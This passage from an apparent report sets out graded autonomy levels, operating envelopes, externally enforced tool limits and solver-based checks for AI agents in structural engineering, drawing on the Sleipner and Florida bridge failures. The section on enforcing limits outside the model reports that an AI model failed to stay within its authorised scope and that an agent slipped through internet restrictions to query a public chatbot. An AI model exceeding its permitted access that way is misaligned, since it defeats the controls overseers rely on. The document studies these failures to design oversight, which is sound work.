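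A 10% margin gives little protection if an agent reads 30 kN per metre as 20, and engineers never intended it to cover such errors. Formichi quotes the standard's own note that it makes no allowance for gross human errors. The Eurocodes' central reliability target is an index, β, of 3.8 for a 50-year design life. This corresponds to a failure probability of Φ(−β), or about 7 in 100,000, where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. That figure allows for uncertainty in things like loads and material strength, but not for errors such as modelling a support that the real structure lacks.

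EN 1990 deals with gross errors by assuming that qualified and experienced personnel do the design and that somebody supervises it adequately, as UNI's *Scope of FprEN 1990* sets out. *Target Reliability*, from the Joint Committee on Structural Safety (JCSS), states that required failure probabilities are conditional on quality measures of this kind. This seems the best technical argument for limiting autonomy. If a firm hands a task to an AI system and also withdraws supervision, it can still run the same code check, but an assumption behind the check's intended reliability no longer holds. The firm would have to show that something else provides the same reliability.

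EN 1990 does not set autonomy levels, but a firm or regulator could use its classes to cap them. An illustrative rule for sizing structural members would allow at most level 4 in CC0 and CC1, level 3 in CC2, level 2 in CC3 and level 1 in CC4. The cap then works alongside the other limits:

permitted level ≤ the lowest of (capability ceiling, consequence cap, level that the evidence supports)

If a system used on a CC2 office could technically work at level 4 but its test results support only level 2, it is limited to level 2.

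One problem with a cap of this kind is that a building's class can hide large differences between its members. An ordinary office may contain a transfer beam, which carries a column from the floors above, and losing that beam is far worse than losing one of its neighbours. JCSS's *Requirements* allows for this by letting the degree of reliability vary with the type of structural element as well as the use of the structure. The cap should also vary by element, and be lower for key elements, on which the stability of the structure depends.

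The other problem is harder to fix. Where the amount of human checking also depends on the consequence class, the low-consequence buildings that qualify for level 4 get the least checking. A wrong beam in a small store may hurt fewer people, but it is also more likely to get built. If one tool sizes beams for a thousand small stores, the total consequences are no longer low. A firm could cap the number of projects that one version of a tool may serve at level 4.

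### The operating envelope

A level also needs boundaries. The operating envelope states the structures and conditions for which somebody has authorised a level. *Toward Pre-Deployment Assurance for Enterprise AI Agents* (2026) gives a formal version for business software that transfers well. An agent's run is a series of steps, each with a situation s and an action a. A step complies with the envelope only if all four of these conditions hold:

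- a belongs to Π, the set of permitted actions, such as writing a trial section to the working copy.
- The subject matter of s lies within Σ, the domains in which the agent may reason, such as office floor beams.
- Every invariant φ is true of s. An invariant is something that must never change, such as the architect's column positions.
- Every rule γ allows a in situation s, such as a rule against accepting a utilisation ratio above 1.0.

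A run complies only if every step stays within the envelope. An agent that moves a column at step 12 and moves it back at step 15 has therefore left the envelope, even though the final model looks correct.

For a structure, the envelope has to cover at least these variables:

- Structure type: the use, the number of storeys, the consequence class, and how the frame resists wind.
- Members: the kind of member, its span and spacing, and how its ends connect to the frame.
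- Materials: the grades, and the catalogue of sections.
- Loads: which kinds, up to what size, and whether they are spread out or concentrated.
- Code: the standard, its edition and its national annex.
- Site: wind, snow, earthquake and ground conditions.
- Method: the type of analysis, and the versions of the solver and the AI model.
- Stage: the point in the project at which the permission ends.

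The edition of the code matters more than usual at present because two generations of the Eurocodes are available. The British standards body BSI will withdraw the first generation on 30 March 2028. Until then, it treats those codes as the applicable standards unless a project or authority specifies otherwise. BSI also warns users to take care when combining provisions from the two generations. An agent with access to both could combine them without anybody noticing.

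The list should include versions because an update can change the system whose results justified the level. Liu and colleagues advise users to reassess an agent whenever its capabilities, tools or deployment change. Test results also limit how wide the envelope can be. For example, Geng and colleagues tested their analysis agents only on frames with fixed bases, so their results would not justify an envelope that includes pinned bases.

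Checking a beam against the envelope does not detect a misread value that still falls within the limits. If the limit is 35 kN per metre and the agent reads a load of 30 as 20, the wrong value passes. An agent can also misread a 12 m span as 8 m and treat a beam outside the envelope as one inside it. The values that decide whether a beam qualifies should therefore come from the architect's model or an engineer, not from the agent's reading of the drawings.

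### Levels 0 to 5 in full

Plevris and Hosamo (2025), in *Responsible AI in structural engineering*, call for "human-in-the-loop" oversight of AI in the profession, as many others do. The phrase is too vague to define what an AI system may do, because it could describe an engineer who recalculates every beam or one who clicks "approve" on eighty beams in a morning. The table below therefore lists a specific human action for each level of the illustrative working scale.

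| Level | Permitted actions | Forbidden actions | Required human act |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0. No AI | None | All | People do the whole task |
| 1. Advises | Read the files it receives, answer questions, suggest options | Write to any project file | The engineer decides and does the work |
| 2. Prepares | Run software and write drafts in a working copy | Use a draft in a later step before a person accepts it; change the project model | A person checks every output against its source or by calculation |
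| 3. Completes a bounded task | Carry the task through to a finished package in the working copy, within the operating envelope | Merge or issue the package; continue outside the envelope | A named person approves the package before release |
| 4. Releases within limits | Release work that meets every set limit | Release anything else; change the limits, the sampling or its own access | People check samples and every exception |
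| 5. No set limits | Any action that the task calls for | None specific to the task | None as routine |

At level 2, an engineer reviews each load before the solver uses it. At level 3, the agent goes from loads to finished schedule before an engineer reviews the whole package. Level 3 saves more time, but an early error can affect more of the later work before anyone reviews it.

If the firm enforces the table, every mistake the agent makes up to level 3 stays in a file that somebody can delete. At level 4, mistakes can have effects outside those files. Level 5 also removes the operating envelope, which goes further than ExxonMobil's framework, where even an A5 agent works within boundaries that people have authorised. None of the sources above would support using level 5 to release structural work, and EN 1990's assumption of adequate supervision counts directly against it.

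The table leaves out delegation. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) separates permission to take part in an action from freedom to complete it alone, and reserves its top level, A4, for agents that may pass part of their authority to others. In the working scale, delegation is an action like any other, so a specification should list it as permitted or forbidden. If an agent may delegate, the agents it delegates to should have no more access than it has.

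### Worked example: floor beams in a braced steel frame

In a braced frame, diagonal members resist the wind, so most floor beams carry only the vertical load from their own strip of floor. An engineer can model such a beam as resting on a simple support at each end, as the earlier formula of load × span² / 8 assumes. Sizing these beams is therefore one of the more self-contained tasks in structural design and a reasonable place to start.

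The limits below are illustrative. They come from neither a code nor test results, and a firm would have to justify its own.

| Variable | Inside the envelope | Outside it |
|---|---|---|
| Building | Braced steel office of up to 4 storeys, CC2 or the local equivalent | Other uses and other frame types |
| Member | Straight rolled I-beam on simple supports, with the slab holding its top flange in place | Cantilevers, beams with large openings, beams in braced bays, transfer beams and other key elements |
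| Span and spacing | Span of 5 to 9 m, spacing up to 3.5 m | Anything larger or smaller |
| Design load | Uniform, up to 35 kN per metre | Concentrated loads, vibrating machinery |
| Bending moment | Up to 300 kN·m | Anything higher |
| Steel and code | One named grade, one catalogue, one edition of the code | Substitutions and mixed editions |
| Result | Utilisation ratio up to 0.90, deflection under imposed load up to span / 360 | Anything higher |
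| Stage | Before any release for ordering steel | Any later change |

Beams in braced bays are outside the agent's task because they can also carry forces from the bracing, which the simple formula does not include. Some floor beams also act as ties that hold the frame together if a column fails. Infoacier's *Steel Buildings in Europe* lists three-dimensional tying among the ways to make a structure robust. An engineer would have to supply the tie force for those beams or remove them from the agent's task. Here too, the engineer is responsible for floor vibration, which can determine the size of a long, light beam.

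The moment limit adds to the span and load limits by restricting beams that combine a long span with a heavy load. A 9 m beam at 35 kN per metre has a moment of 35 × 9² / 8, or about 354 kN·m, almost 50% more than the 240 kN·m of the 8 m beam. A firm that had tested mostly mid-sized beams would have little evidence about beams like this. With the moment capped at 300 kN·m, a beam carrying the full 35 kN per metre can span only about 8.3 m.

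Each step of the task then gets its own level.

| Step | Level | Permitted actions | Forbidden actions | Required human act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read the loads | 2 | Extract each load and cite the page it came from | Send a load to the solver before a person accepts it | The engineer compares every load with the brief and the drawings |
| Run the analysis | 3 | Build and run the beam model in the working copy | Alter supports, layout or solver settings | The engineer approves the analysis as part of the package |
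| Choose the section | 3 | Select the lightest section that passes every limit | Go outside the catalogue or relax a limit | The engineer approves the beam schedule |
| Enter it in the model | 3 | Place the sections in the working copy | Change the project model | The engineer merges the approved sections |
| Release for ordering or construction | 0 | None | All | The engineer of record releases the documents |

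Reading the loads looks like the most clerical of the agent's steps, but it has the lowest autonomy level because later steps are unlikely to expose a misread load. The engineer has the best chance of catching one when comparing the agent's figure with the basis of design.

If the results were good enough, and the cap for CC2 allowed an exception for minor beams, the firm might raise the last two of the agent's steps to level 4 for spans of up to 7 m. The agent would then merge its own changes into the project model, and the engineer would review a sample of them and every change that had failed the limit checks. A bad merge would be easy to undo because a person would still have to release the steel order. Letting the agent order the steel would also count as level 4, but it would be a much bigger step. A specification therefore has to list the actions the agent may take, not just the level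 number.

### Enforcing the limits outside the model

Typing these limits into the agent's instructions would be easy for a firm, but the limits would then depend on a language model following them every time. In September 2026 OpenAI shelved a model, GPT-6.1 Astra, after tests in which it did not reliably stay within its authorised scope, according to Mint's *OpenAI scraps release of new AI model over safety concerns*. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports that the company released a successor in November.

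Safin and Balta put the limits in the tools instead. They call this "tool fencing", and it comes in two forms. A firm can restrict what a tool may reach, such as one folder of documents, or the values that it accepts. The tool checks each request before acting, so a forbidden request fails whatever the model intended. They also recommend taking away any tool that the task does not need. For the floor beams, enforcement would have three parts:

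- File permissions. The agent has its own account, which can read the brief and the architect's model and can write only to the working copy. The project model is read-only for that account.
- Tool access. The agent reaches the solver through a small program that takes the span from the architect's model and refuses anything outside 5 to 9 m, or above 35 kN per metre or 300 kN·m. The agent has no tool for email, purchasing or issuing drawings, and it cannot edit the program that holds the limits.
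- Release credentials. The password, key or digital seal that issues a drawing stays with the engineer of record, on a system that the agent's account cannot reach.

The agent should have a separate account with its own narrow rights, and the engineer's name should be recorded with each of its actions. ExxonMobil's data system passes the identity of the person who made the request through to each tool, which helps to show afterwards who started what. If a structural firm copied this and the tools also gave the agent that person's rights, an agent working for the engineer of record could issue drawings.

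Controls outside the AI model can have gaps too. Mint reports that an OpenAI agent got through a gap in the company's internet restrictions and queried a public chatbot. According to Bloomberg, OpenAI resumed training its most capable models only after cutting off their internet access, so it tightened an external control rather than rewording an instruction. Before putting an agent into use, a structural firm can check for gaps by logging in as the agent and trying to change the project model, submit a 12 m beam and issue a drawing, all of which should fail. The firm should repeat the test after every software update, since an update can reset permissions.

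## Automatic checks a design must pass

File permissions and restricted tools can stop an agent from issuing a drawing, but an agent that stays within those limits can still choose a beam that is too weak. A firm therefore needs gates that test the design itself, and it already has the main parts, a solver and a code check. The newer step is to connect them to a language model so that a failed check sends the design back for repair and the model cannot overrule the result.

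### The repair loop

Language models are unreliable at correcting themselves. Luo, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Verification-driven closed-loop multi-agent large language model framework for code-compliant structural design*, cite research in which models that reviewed their own reasoning without outside feedback sometimes turned right answers into wrong ones. Their system, from Fuzhou University in China, takes its corrections from calculations instead:

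1. A language model turns a written request into a structure with dimensions, materials and trial sections.
2. A solver computes the stresses and movements.
3. A code check compares them with the limits and lists every violation, with the computed value, the limit and the size of the excess.
4. If the list is empty, the design passes. Otherwise a program writes the list into a new prompt and adds a direction, such as to deepen the section and on no account reduce it.
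5. The language model proposes new sections, and the solver and code check run again, for up to ten rounds.

Suppose the agent tries a section with a capacity of 200 kN·m for the 8 m office beam, which must carry a moment of 240 kN·m. The moment exceeds the capacity by 20%, and the new prompt includes this result. The model then proposes a section with a capacity of 300 kN·m, the ratio of moment to capacity drops from 1.20 to 0.80, and the beam passes.

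A real design has dozens of limits, so the loop needs a rule for combining them. Jiang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *VIBE BUILDING*, give each check a margin:

ρ = s × (limit − q) / |limit|

Here q is the computed quantity. The sign s is +1 where q must stay below the limit and −1 where it must stay above it, so a positive margin always means that q is on the permitted side of the limit. The design passes only if its smallest margin is at least zero. The beam's utilisation ratio of 0.80 against a limit of 1.0 gives a strength margin of 0.20. If its deflection margin were −0.03, the beam would fail, even though the average of the two margins would be positive.

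### PE-Loop and VB-Bench

Jiang and colleagues built a system around this rule, PE-Loop ("physics engine in the loop"), which designs concrete building frames. A language model makes only the coarse choices, such as whether to stiffen the building with a concrete core or a wall, and an ordinary search program sets the column size. The program first tests the largest of 45 sizes, which run from 0.30 to 2.50 m. If that column fails, the language model receives the list of broken limits and picks one change. If it passes, the program repeatedly halves the range to find the smallest column that passes. After three changes or 15 solver runs without success, PE-Loop reports that it has found no design, which is a form of escalation.

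To test it, they assembled VB-Bench, a set of 3,577 buildings with limits from six families of building codes (Chinese, European, American, Japanese, Indian and New Zealand). Of these, 832 are synthetic, 2,010 are reconstructed from the literature, 658 are based on real buildings, and 77 are towers with complicated shapes.

The scores come from a much smaller sample. Jiang and colleagues tested the systems on 260 of the buildings and compared them on the 130 where the designer must add a core or a wall because resizing the members is not enough. The rest showed little difference between the systems, because every system passed about 94 to 98% of the time where resizing was enough, and none solved any of the 20 tallest buildings.

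PE-Loop was compared with four general-purpose agents: Codex, Openclaw, DeepSeek Harness and Claude Code. All five systems ran with each of four language models, three times per building, which gave 390 answers for each pairing of system and model. The general-purpose agents could call the same solver up to 15 times, but they decided for themselves when to stop and what to submit.

Jiang and colleagues then tested the finished designs with three checks that the loop had not used. PE-Loop's results are given below as shares of all 390 answers.

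| Language model | Passed in the loop | Also passed earthquake check | Also passed wind check | Also passed beam-proportion check | Passed everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 91.3% | 60.8% | 70.0% | 46.4% | 35.6% |
| Qwen3.8-Flash | 77.4% | 58.2% | 68.7% | 34.9% | 23.6% |
| GLM 5.2 Fast | 76.9% | 59.2% | 66.9% | 40.0% | 27.2% |
| Kimi K3 | 83.1% | 61.5% | 71.0% | 43.3% | 28.2% |

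The earthquake check applies a recorded ground motion to the model, whereas the loop had used a simpler equivalent load. The wind check applies ten-minute records of gusting wind. The third check, which needs no solver, is a rule from the Chinese codes that a beam's clear span must be at least four times its depth. It rejected more designs than either of the other two.

PE-Loop did poorly on this rule because it thickens the columns before it changes the layout. In its template, a thicker column comes with a deeper beam and leaves a shorter gap for the beam to span. With columns 6 m apart, a design breaks the rule once the columns are 1.45 m thick. Nothing in the loop discouraged columns this thick.

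The table shows results from a setting where PE-Loop did not enforce the beam rule while designing. Jiang and colleagues also tried enforcing it, but only with DeepSeek-V4-Flash. The in-loop pass rate fell from 91.3% to 61.5%, but the share of designs that passed every check rose from 35.6% to 45.4%, and the designs used about 10% less concrete. A firm that chose between the settings by in-loop pass rate would have picked the worse one.

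PE-Loop had the highest fully verified rate with three of the four language models, though no pairing reached 50%. With GLM 5.2 Fast, Openclaw scored 30.5% and PE-Loop 27.2%, a gap that could easily be due to chance.

### Who gets to accept the design

Jiang and colleagues conclude that reliability depends more on who accepts the design than on which language model proposes it. PE-Loop's earthquake results barely change from model to model, whereas Codex passed 83% of designs in the loop with GLM 5.2 Fast and 14% with Qwen3.8-Flash. But the comparison also reflects speed, because every run was capped at 30 minutes. Openclaw with Kimi K3 reached that cap on 93% of its answers, which is little evidence about its judgement.

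A cleaner experiment replaced only the solver's verdict in PE-Loop with a language model's. In three runs on each of 60 of the buildings, the language model accepted 89 of 180 designs. The solver found that 52 of those 89 (58.43%) broke at least one limit. A stronger language model did hardly better, as 56.94% of the designs it accepted broke a limit.

The judge saw the brief, the limits and the design but none of the solver's results, so it had to guess what a calculation would show. The experiment therefore doesn't show how well a language model would do if it had those results. The solver made no false acceptances, but this isn't evidence of its accuracy, because the same solver marked the answers. The finding is still useful to a design office because it shows that an agent's statement that a frame complies with the code is worth very little unless a solver run supports it.

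The language model's own contribution was modest. On a separate set of 59 easier buildings, PE-Loop and a search program with no language model each found compliant designs for 58. PE-Loop used fewer solver runs, and its designs did better in the wind check. When Jiang and colleagues gave the language model more freedom, allowing 25 solver runs and a fourth change, the in-loop pass rate fell from 91.5% to 81.5% because the model sometimes rearranged buildings that only needed different member sizes.

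### Three layers of checking at Fuzhou

A solver's verdict is only as good as the solver and the model it receives. Luo and colleagues put a check on each of these, so their system has three layers:

- The solver. Ten standard problems with known answers, two for each type of structure, run again after any change to the analysis software. Errors must stay below 1% where a textbook formula gives the answer, and below 2 to 3% where a model in separate software, ANSYS, supplies it.
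- The model. Before each analysis, a program confirms that the model contains points, that something supports it and that it carries loads. The user then sees a drawing of the structure, with its dimensions, supports and loads, and confirms it.
- The result. The code check compares deflection, stress and the slenderness of compression members with their limits, and sends any violations to the repair loop.

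They tried it on 44 cases: 29 beams of three kinds, six trusses and nine frames. Without the loop, 56.8% complied. With it, 98.6% of 440 runs did. A single prompt, one agent with all the tools, and a team of agents without the loop all scored exactly 56.8%, so adding agents achieved nothing by itself. Trusses went from 0% to 100% and frames from 0% to 93.3%, while the simply supported beams and cantilevers had complied from the start. (Elsewhere the paper counts eight of those beams among the cases that began undersized, an inconsistency that it does not explain.)

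About six runs, all of them frames, were still non-compliant after ten rounds of repair. The system can resize a frame's members but cannot rearrange them, and the arrangement was the problem. It stopped with a warning, listed the remaining violations, marked the design as failed and left the decision to the engineer. This is the right behaviour, and in practice it may be more valuable than one more percentage point of compliance.

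The middle layer is the weakest. The automatic part of the check passes a frame that has lost one of its six supports, because the frame still has some. An attentive user might notice the missing support in the drawing, but in the experiments a script, not a person, confirmed the drawing every time. The 98.6% figure therefore doesn't measure how often a person would notice that the agent had misread the span.

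Both papers are preprints, and in both, the people who built the system also designed the test and reported the scores. Luo and colleagues covered only flat, linear elastic structures and compared two language models on just five cases. Jiang and colleagues describe their designs as schematic, and no licensed engineer reviewed them. The large effects, such as trusses going from 0% to 100%, are unlikely to be due to chance, but it is much less certain how they would carry over to an ordinary office building with an incomplete brief.

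### What a solver cannot catch

Luo and colleagues limit the deflection of a simply supported beam to its span divided by 250, which is 36 mm for a 9 m beam. If the solver computes 31 mm, the margin is (36 − 31) / 36, or about 0.14, and the beam passes. But if the true load is 25% higher than the load in the model, the true deflection is 31 × 1.25 = 38.75 mm, because deflection grows in proportion to load. The true margin is then about −0.08, so the beam should have failed the check, even though the solver and the code check both worked correctly.

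Running the loop again would not help, because each round starts from the same load. A second solver would also return 31 mm. If the mistake lay in the physical model, the later checks in VB-Bench would return 31 mm too. Jiang and colleagues point out that those checks share the loop's model and cannot detect errors in its form.

VB-Bench also avoids the problem of misread input by scoring each design against the true building, even when the system worked from its own estimate based on a sketch or photograph. Jiang and colleagues did this to separate design errors from errors of perception. A design office has no such reference to check against. StructureClaw-Bench, another recent benchmark, grades more of the process, from the request through to the report.

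Optimisation makes an undetected input error more dangerous. The 9 m beam can take a load up to 36 / 31, or about 16%, higher than the modelled load. An engineer who rounds up to the next section leaves a larger margin than that, often without thinking about it. A program that searches for the smallest member that passes uses up the margin. In the Fuzhou tests, the loop cut material by 5.8% and lowered the average of the lowest safety factors from about 10.4 to 6.7. Those factors are still generous, but they leave less room for an input error. A firm can keep some margin by capping the ratio below 1.0, as the illustrative floor-beam envelope does at 0.90. That covers a true load up to about 11% higher than the modelled load, but not the earlier misreading of 30 kN per metre as 20.

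### Sleipner A

Engineers learned this from an expensive failure long before language models existed. On 23 August 1991, the concrete base of the Sleipner A gas platform sank in a Norwegian fjord while its builders were lowering it into the water for a test. Lindberg writes in *Sleipner A GBS* that there was a loud bang, that water leaked in far too fast for the pumps, and that the whole structure was lost about 18 minutes later. All 22 people on board escaped unhurt. SINTEF, the Norwegian research organisation that advised the investigation, put the total loss at about $700 million.

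The base was a cluster of 24 concrete cells. Seawater filled the small triangular spaces between them, called tricells. The tricell walls had to resist the water's pressure, and one of them broke.

The designers had analysed the base with a model of 23,000 elements. According to Oil & Gas Journal's *STATOIL CITES DESIGN ERRORS IN SLEIPNER STRUCTURE LOSS* (1991), a report on the owner's investigation, the model's shear forces in the failed area were only 53% of their correct values. Shear is the force that tends to slice through a wall, and the designers used it to decide how much steel the wall needed. SINTEF traced the error to the model's poor approximation of the tricell.

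The strength calculation was wrong too. Collins, Vecchio and colleagues studied the failure for the firm that had designed the base (*FAILURE OF AN OFFSHORE PLATFORM*, 2000). The wall had to withstand the pressure of 70 m of water with a safety factor of 1.5, so it should not have failed below 105 m. The formula in the Norwegian concrete code predicted failure at 120 m, but the wall broke at about 65 m. On those figures, the wall would have passed the code formula even if the designers had known the right forces. The owner's investigators also concluded that correct forces would not have produced a correct design, because the joint between the walls needed its own detailed analysis.

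The cause is unusually well established. The builder's and owner's investigations reached the same main conclusion, and tests on eight full-scale sections confirmed it, according to the Norwegian Petroleum Museum's *The Sleipner sinking and Draugen* (2018).

Engineers checked the design by hand at critical locations that the software selected. The software never selected the ends of the tricell walls, because it had underestimated the force and overestimated the strength there. Collins and colleagues add that expensive and very formal quality assurance also missed the errors. The same could happen with an AI system that flags its own doubtful beams for review, because it won't flag a beam if it hasn't detected the mistake. At level 4, where people check samples and exceptions, somebody other than the agent should therefore choose the samples.

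A short hand calculation would have exposed the wrong force. *The Sleipner Incident* (2016), by the engineering simulation association NAFEMS, shows that the balance of forces alone sets the shear at the end of the wall at half the pressure times the span, whatever the stiffness of the joint. For a wall spanning 5 m under a pressure of 1 N per square metre, that gives 2.5 N for each metre of wall, and a model that returned 53% of it would have given about 1.3 N. When NAFEMS remodelled the tricell, the forces at the model's nodes matched the hand calculation, but a common method of calculating the shear from the computed stresses gave the wrong sign on coarse models and was still off by up to about 20% on the finest, depending on where the engineer took the reading.

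Software could make this comparison for every wall and beam in a building. *Lessons to be Learned from the Sleipner Accident* (Ivar, 1997) called for commercial programs to warn users automatically when a result is at risk of error. The designers of the replacement base went back to the hand methods of 20 years earlier, and most of the new structure had been built before the new computer results arrived.

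### Dividing the errors between gates and people

An automatic gate can catch an error only if it has something to compare the design with. A code check uses the code's limits, a standard problem has a known answer, and a hand formula gives an independent estimate. If a load is stated only in a sentence of the brief that no one but the agent has read, the gate has nothing to check that load against.

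| Error | What an automatic gate can do | What a person must do |
|---|---|---|
| Member too weak for the load in the model | Catch it, if every margin must be at least zero | Set the limits |
| Fault in the solver or its connection to the agent | Catch many, by rerunning problems with known answers after each update | Choose problems that resemble the real work |
| Missing loads, or a model with no supports | Catch it before the analysis | Look for the single support that is missing or should not be there |
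| Span that differs from the architect's model | Catch it, by comparing the two models | Confirm that the architect's model is current |
| Load misread from a document | Catch only implausible values | Compare it with the document |
| Rule that nobody put in the code check | Nothing | Notice that it applies, and add it |
| Forces wrong because the model is too crude | Catch some, by comparison with a hand formula or a separately built model | Decide how the structure carries its load |
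| Code formula that does not suit the member | Nothing | Recognise the case and ask for a special analysis or test |

Gates are suited to catching most of the errors in the first four rows of the floor-beam example. Checking eighty utilisation ratios by eye is a poor use of an engineer's time, and a program will do it more consistently. A firm could release a beam schedule only if the standard problems still pass, the spans match the architect's model, the forces at the supports agree with a hand formula, and the worst margin is at least zero. The hand-formula check guards against a faulty model but not against a misread load, because the formula would use the same wrong number.

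PE-Loop met the limits it was given but broke VB-Bench's beam-proportion rule, which was not among them. This shows that someone needs to be responsible for the list of limits. An engineer who finds a missing rule should add it to the loop, as Jiang and colleagues did, so that the next design must satisfy it.

The remaining errors are made when somebody decides what the loads are and how the structure works. An engineer should review both decisions before the solver starts, as the floor-beam example already requires for the loads.

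## What human supervisors must check, and how well checking works

Engineers already check each other's loads and structural models, and some authorities set the level of checking by how much harm a mistake could do. Examples include the rules for England's main roads, the European structural standards and the rules in the Canadian province of British Columbia. These were written for human designers, so a firm that uses AI has to decide who counts as the designer and who as the checker.

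### Who checks, and what they redo

National Highways, which runs England's motorways and major trunk roads, sorts bridges, culverts and retaining walls into categories 0 to 3 in its standard *Technical approval of highway structures* (2025), better known as CG 300. It had superseded this version by April 2026, so a live project needs the current one. BSI's *EN 1990* (2002), a first-generation Eurocode, has three design supervision levels (DSL), each linked to a class of required reliability. Engineers and Geoscientists BC, British Columbia's regulator, recognises two types of review, which it explains in its *Guide to the Standard for Documented Independent Review of Structural Designs* (2023).

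| Grade | Typical use | Who checks | What they redo |
|---|---|---|---|
| CG 300, category 0 | Single span under 5 m | Another engineer, who may be on the design team | The analysis, with their own model |
| CG 300, category 1 | Simple single span of 5 m to under 20 m | As for category 0 | As for category 0 |
| CG 300, category 2 | Anything not in 0, 1 or 3 | A team independent of the designers, possibly in the same firm | As for category 0 |
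| CG 300, category 3 | Spans over 50 m, novel or complex structures | A team from another organisation, which the approving authority accepts | As for category 0 |
| EN 1990, DSL1 | Low consequences | The person who did the design | Method left open |
| EN 1990, DSL2 | Medium consequences | Someone else, under the firm's own procedure | Method left open |
| EN 1990, DSL3 | High consequences | A different organisation | Method left open |
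| British Columbia, Type 1 | Familiar structures with well-defined solutions | An experienced engineer who took no part in the design, possibly in the same firm | Calculations for a sample of members |
| British Columbia, Type 2 | Unfamiliar or irregular structures | As for Type 1, but from another firm | As for Type 1 |

CG 300 has the strictest rules on how checking is done. The designer and the checker may compare results but may not exchange calculation sheets. The checker takes responsibility for the software used in the check and confirms that the drawings correctly reflect the calculations. If the two cannot settle a disagreement, it goes to the technical approval authority, which acts for the road's owner.

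For most structures in categories 1 to 3, the parties first sign an "approval in principle", which records the loads, standards and methods of analysis. The authority agrees these criteria but does not review the calculations. If the designer later departs from the approval, it becomes invalid until the authority agrees a revision.

That procedure would suit AI-prepared work, because people settle the inputs before an agent starts. But the checker works from the agreed criteria, so a wrong load in the document can enter both models. National Highways requires checkers to report any criteria they think need changing, but they have to notice the problem first.

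The supervision levels in EN 1990 are guidance, because they appear in an informative annex. For the highest reliability class, the annex normally recommends measures such as extra supervision in preference to the load factor of 1.1. This makes sense because the load factors do not cover human error, which BSI describes as a significant influence on how often structures fail. A lighting pole can stay in the lowest reliability class to save money and still receive a higher level of supervision.

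British Columbia distinguishes between checking a structural design and independently reviewing it. Checkers go through the components in detail, while independent reviewers consider the structure as a whole, do calculations for a representative sample, and must look further if the sample suggests a problem. Most designs need both before being issued for construction. The engineer of record chooses the type of review in a written risk assessment, after the concept is ready and before detailed design begins. According to Engineers and Geoscientists BC, an outside reviewer can help because engineers in the same firm are more likely to share past projects, policies and ways of approaching a problem.

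### Matching the checks to autonomy levels

None of these systems mentions AI autonomy, so the matches below are a judgement.

| Autonomy level | Nearest existing check | Minimum human check |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | CG 300 categories 0 and 1, EN 1990 DSL2 | An engineer checks every output against its source or by calculation |
| 3 | CG 300 category 2, British Columbia Type 1 | Someone who did not set up the agent's task checks the whole package, with their own calculation, before release |
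| 4 | British Columbia's rules for repetitive components | An outside engineer reviews the first designs. People then check samples and every exception, and review the system again after any change |

These checks are in addition to those the structure already requires. A category 3 bridge still needs a checker from another organisation, even if the AI system only works at level 2.

DSL1, which relies on self-checking, has no safe equivalent for AI, because the agent that did the design would be approving its own work. An engineer who wrote the agent's instructions and then approves the result is also partly self-checking, since someone who misread the brief when writing the instructions will probably misread it the same way when checking the design. At level 3, the approver should therefore be someone other than the engineer who wrote the instructions.

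Level 4, where some work goes out before any person has checked it, has the weakest precedent. British Columbia does not require a separate independent review for every copy of a repetitive component, such as a standard roof joist, but it still requires the ordinary documented check, so this precedent stops short of level 4. The firm must have the initial design independently reviewed, write down what counts as repetitive, and arrange further reviews at intervals, each covering at least the changes since the last. For an AI system, a new version of the language model should count as a change.

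### The Florida bridge

A check by a separate company can still fail. On 15 March 2018, a pedestrian bridge under construction at Florida International University fell onto the road below. One bridge worker and five people in vehicles died, and ten others were injured. The span was 174 feet (53 m) long and weighed 950 tons, according to AASHTO Journal's *NTSB*, a news report on the accident board's hearing. Humans made the errors and carried out the failed review, and no AI was to blame.

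The NTSB, the US agency that investigates transport accidents, attributed the collapse to errors by the designer, FIGG Bridge Engineers, in calculations for a joint where two members of the concrete truss met the deck. The load on the joint was almost double FIGG's figure, Construction Dive reports, and FIGG had also overestimated the joint's resistance to shear. If the calculated utilisation ratio had been 0.80, doubling the load alone would have raised it to 1.60. As with Sleipner A, the designers had made mistakes about both load and resistance, and both made the structure look safer than it was.

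Another firm, Louis Berger, had reviewed the design, and the NTSB named its inadequate review as a contributing cause. FIGG hired the reviewer itself, according to the NTSB. FIGG had first planned to have another of its own offices do the review, the trade magazine ENR reports. The review fee fell from $110,000 to $61,000, and the review did not cover the truss joints or the intermediate stages of construction. An NTSB board member wrote that Louis Berger cut its bid to win the work and also reduced the scope, according to ENR's *NTSB Vice Chairman Slams Design-Construction Team for Miami Bridge Collapse*.

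The firm was not qualified for this kind of review either. The Florida Department of Transportation's website had listed it as qualified, but the department later called the listing a technical error.

Investigators from OSHA, the US workplace safety agency, asked why nobody had questioned the missing stages. According to the investigators, quoted in ENR, the university and the department may not have known about the gap, but FIGG did. A client who receives a certificate of independent review therefore needs to see what the reviewer checked and what was left out.

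Under CG 300, the bridge's 53 m span alone would have put it in category 3, which requires a checker accepted by the approving authority to examine every aspect of the design. We cannot know whether that check would have found the error, but a review that skipped the joints would not have met the standard.

The joint also cracked before the collapse. FIGG's engineer of record did not recognise what the cracks meant and did not get an independent review of the plan to deal with them. Workers were retensioning one of the truss members when the bridge fell, and the accident board regarded that work as a change to the design. A late repair or substitution proposed by an AI agent also needs to be treated as a design change, however small it looks, because the earlier approval does not cover it.

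### What a useful check contains

A checker of AI work should start with the inputs and assumptions. In the four-storey office, if the floor carries a design load of 10 kN per square metre and the beams are 3 m apart, each beam carries 10 × 3 = 30 kN per metre. The checker should work this out from the basis of design and the architect's plan before looking at the agent's figure. Someone who starts from the agent's misread load of 20 kN per metre will get the same moment as the agent, 160 kN·m, and the wrong result will appear to be confirmed. The checker should also confirm the supports, the edition of the code, and whether the slab holds the top of each beam in place.

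The checker should next trace the load path, the route by which a load reaches the ground, from slab to beam to column to foundation. An interior column in 9 m by 8 m bays supports 72 square metres of each floor, so it should receive about 720 kN per floor. If the agent's model gives 480 kN, a third of the load is missing. This comparison takes a minute and can expose an error that affects every beam on the floor. The checker should also trace the wind load, which takes a different route through the floors and diagonal bracing to the foundations, because an agent can size every member correctly for the forces on it and still leave out the brace that connects two of them.

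The supervisor then checks the agent's analysis with a separate calculation. For an ordinary floor beam, the formula load × span² / 8 is enough. For an irregular frame, someone should build a second model from the drawings. Copying the agent's model into another program is a much weaker check, because any wrong support would be copied too and both programs would give the same wrong answer.

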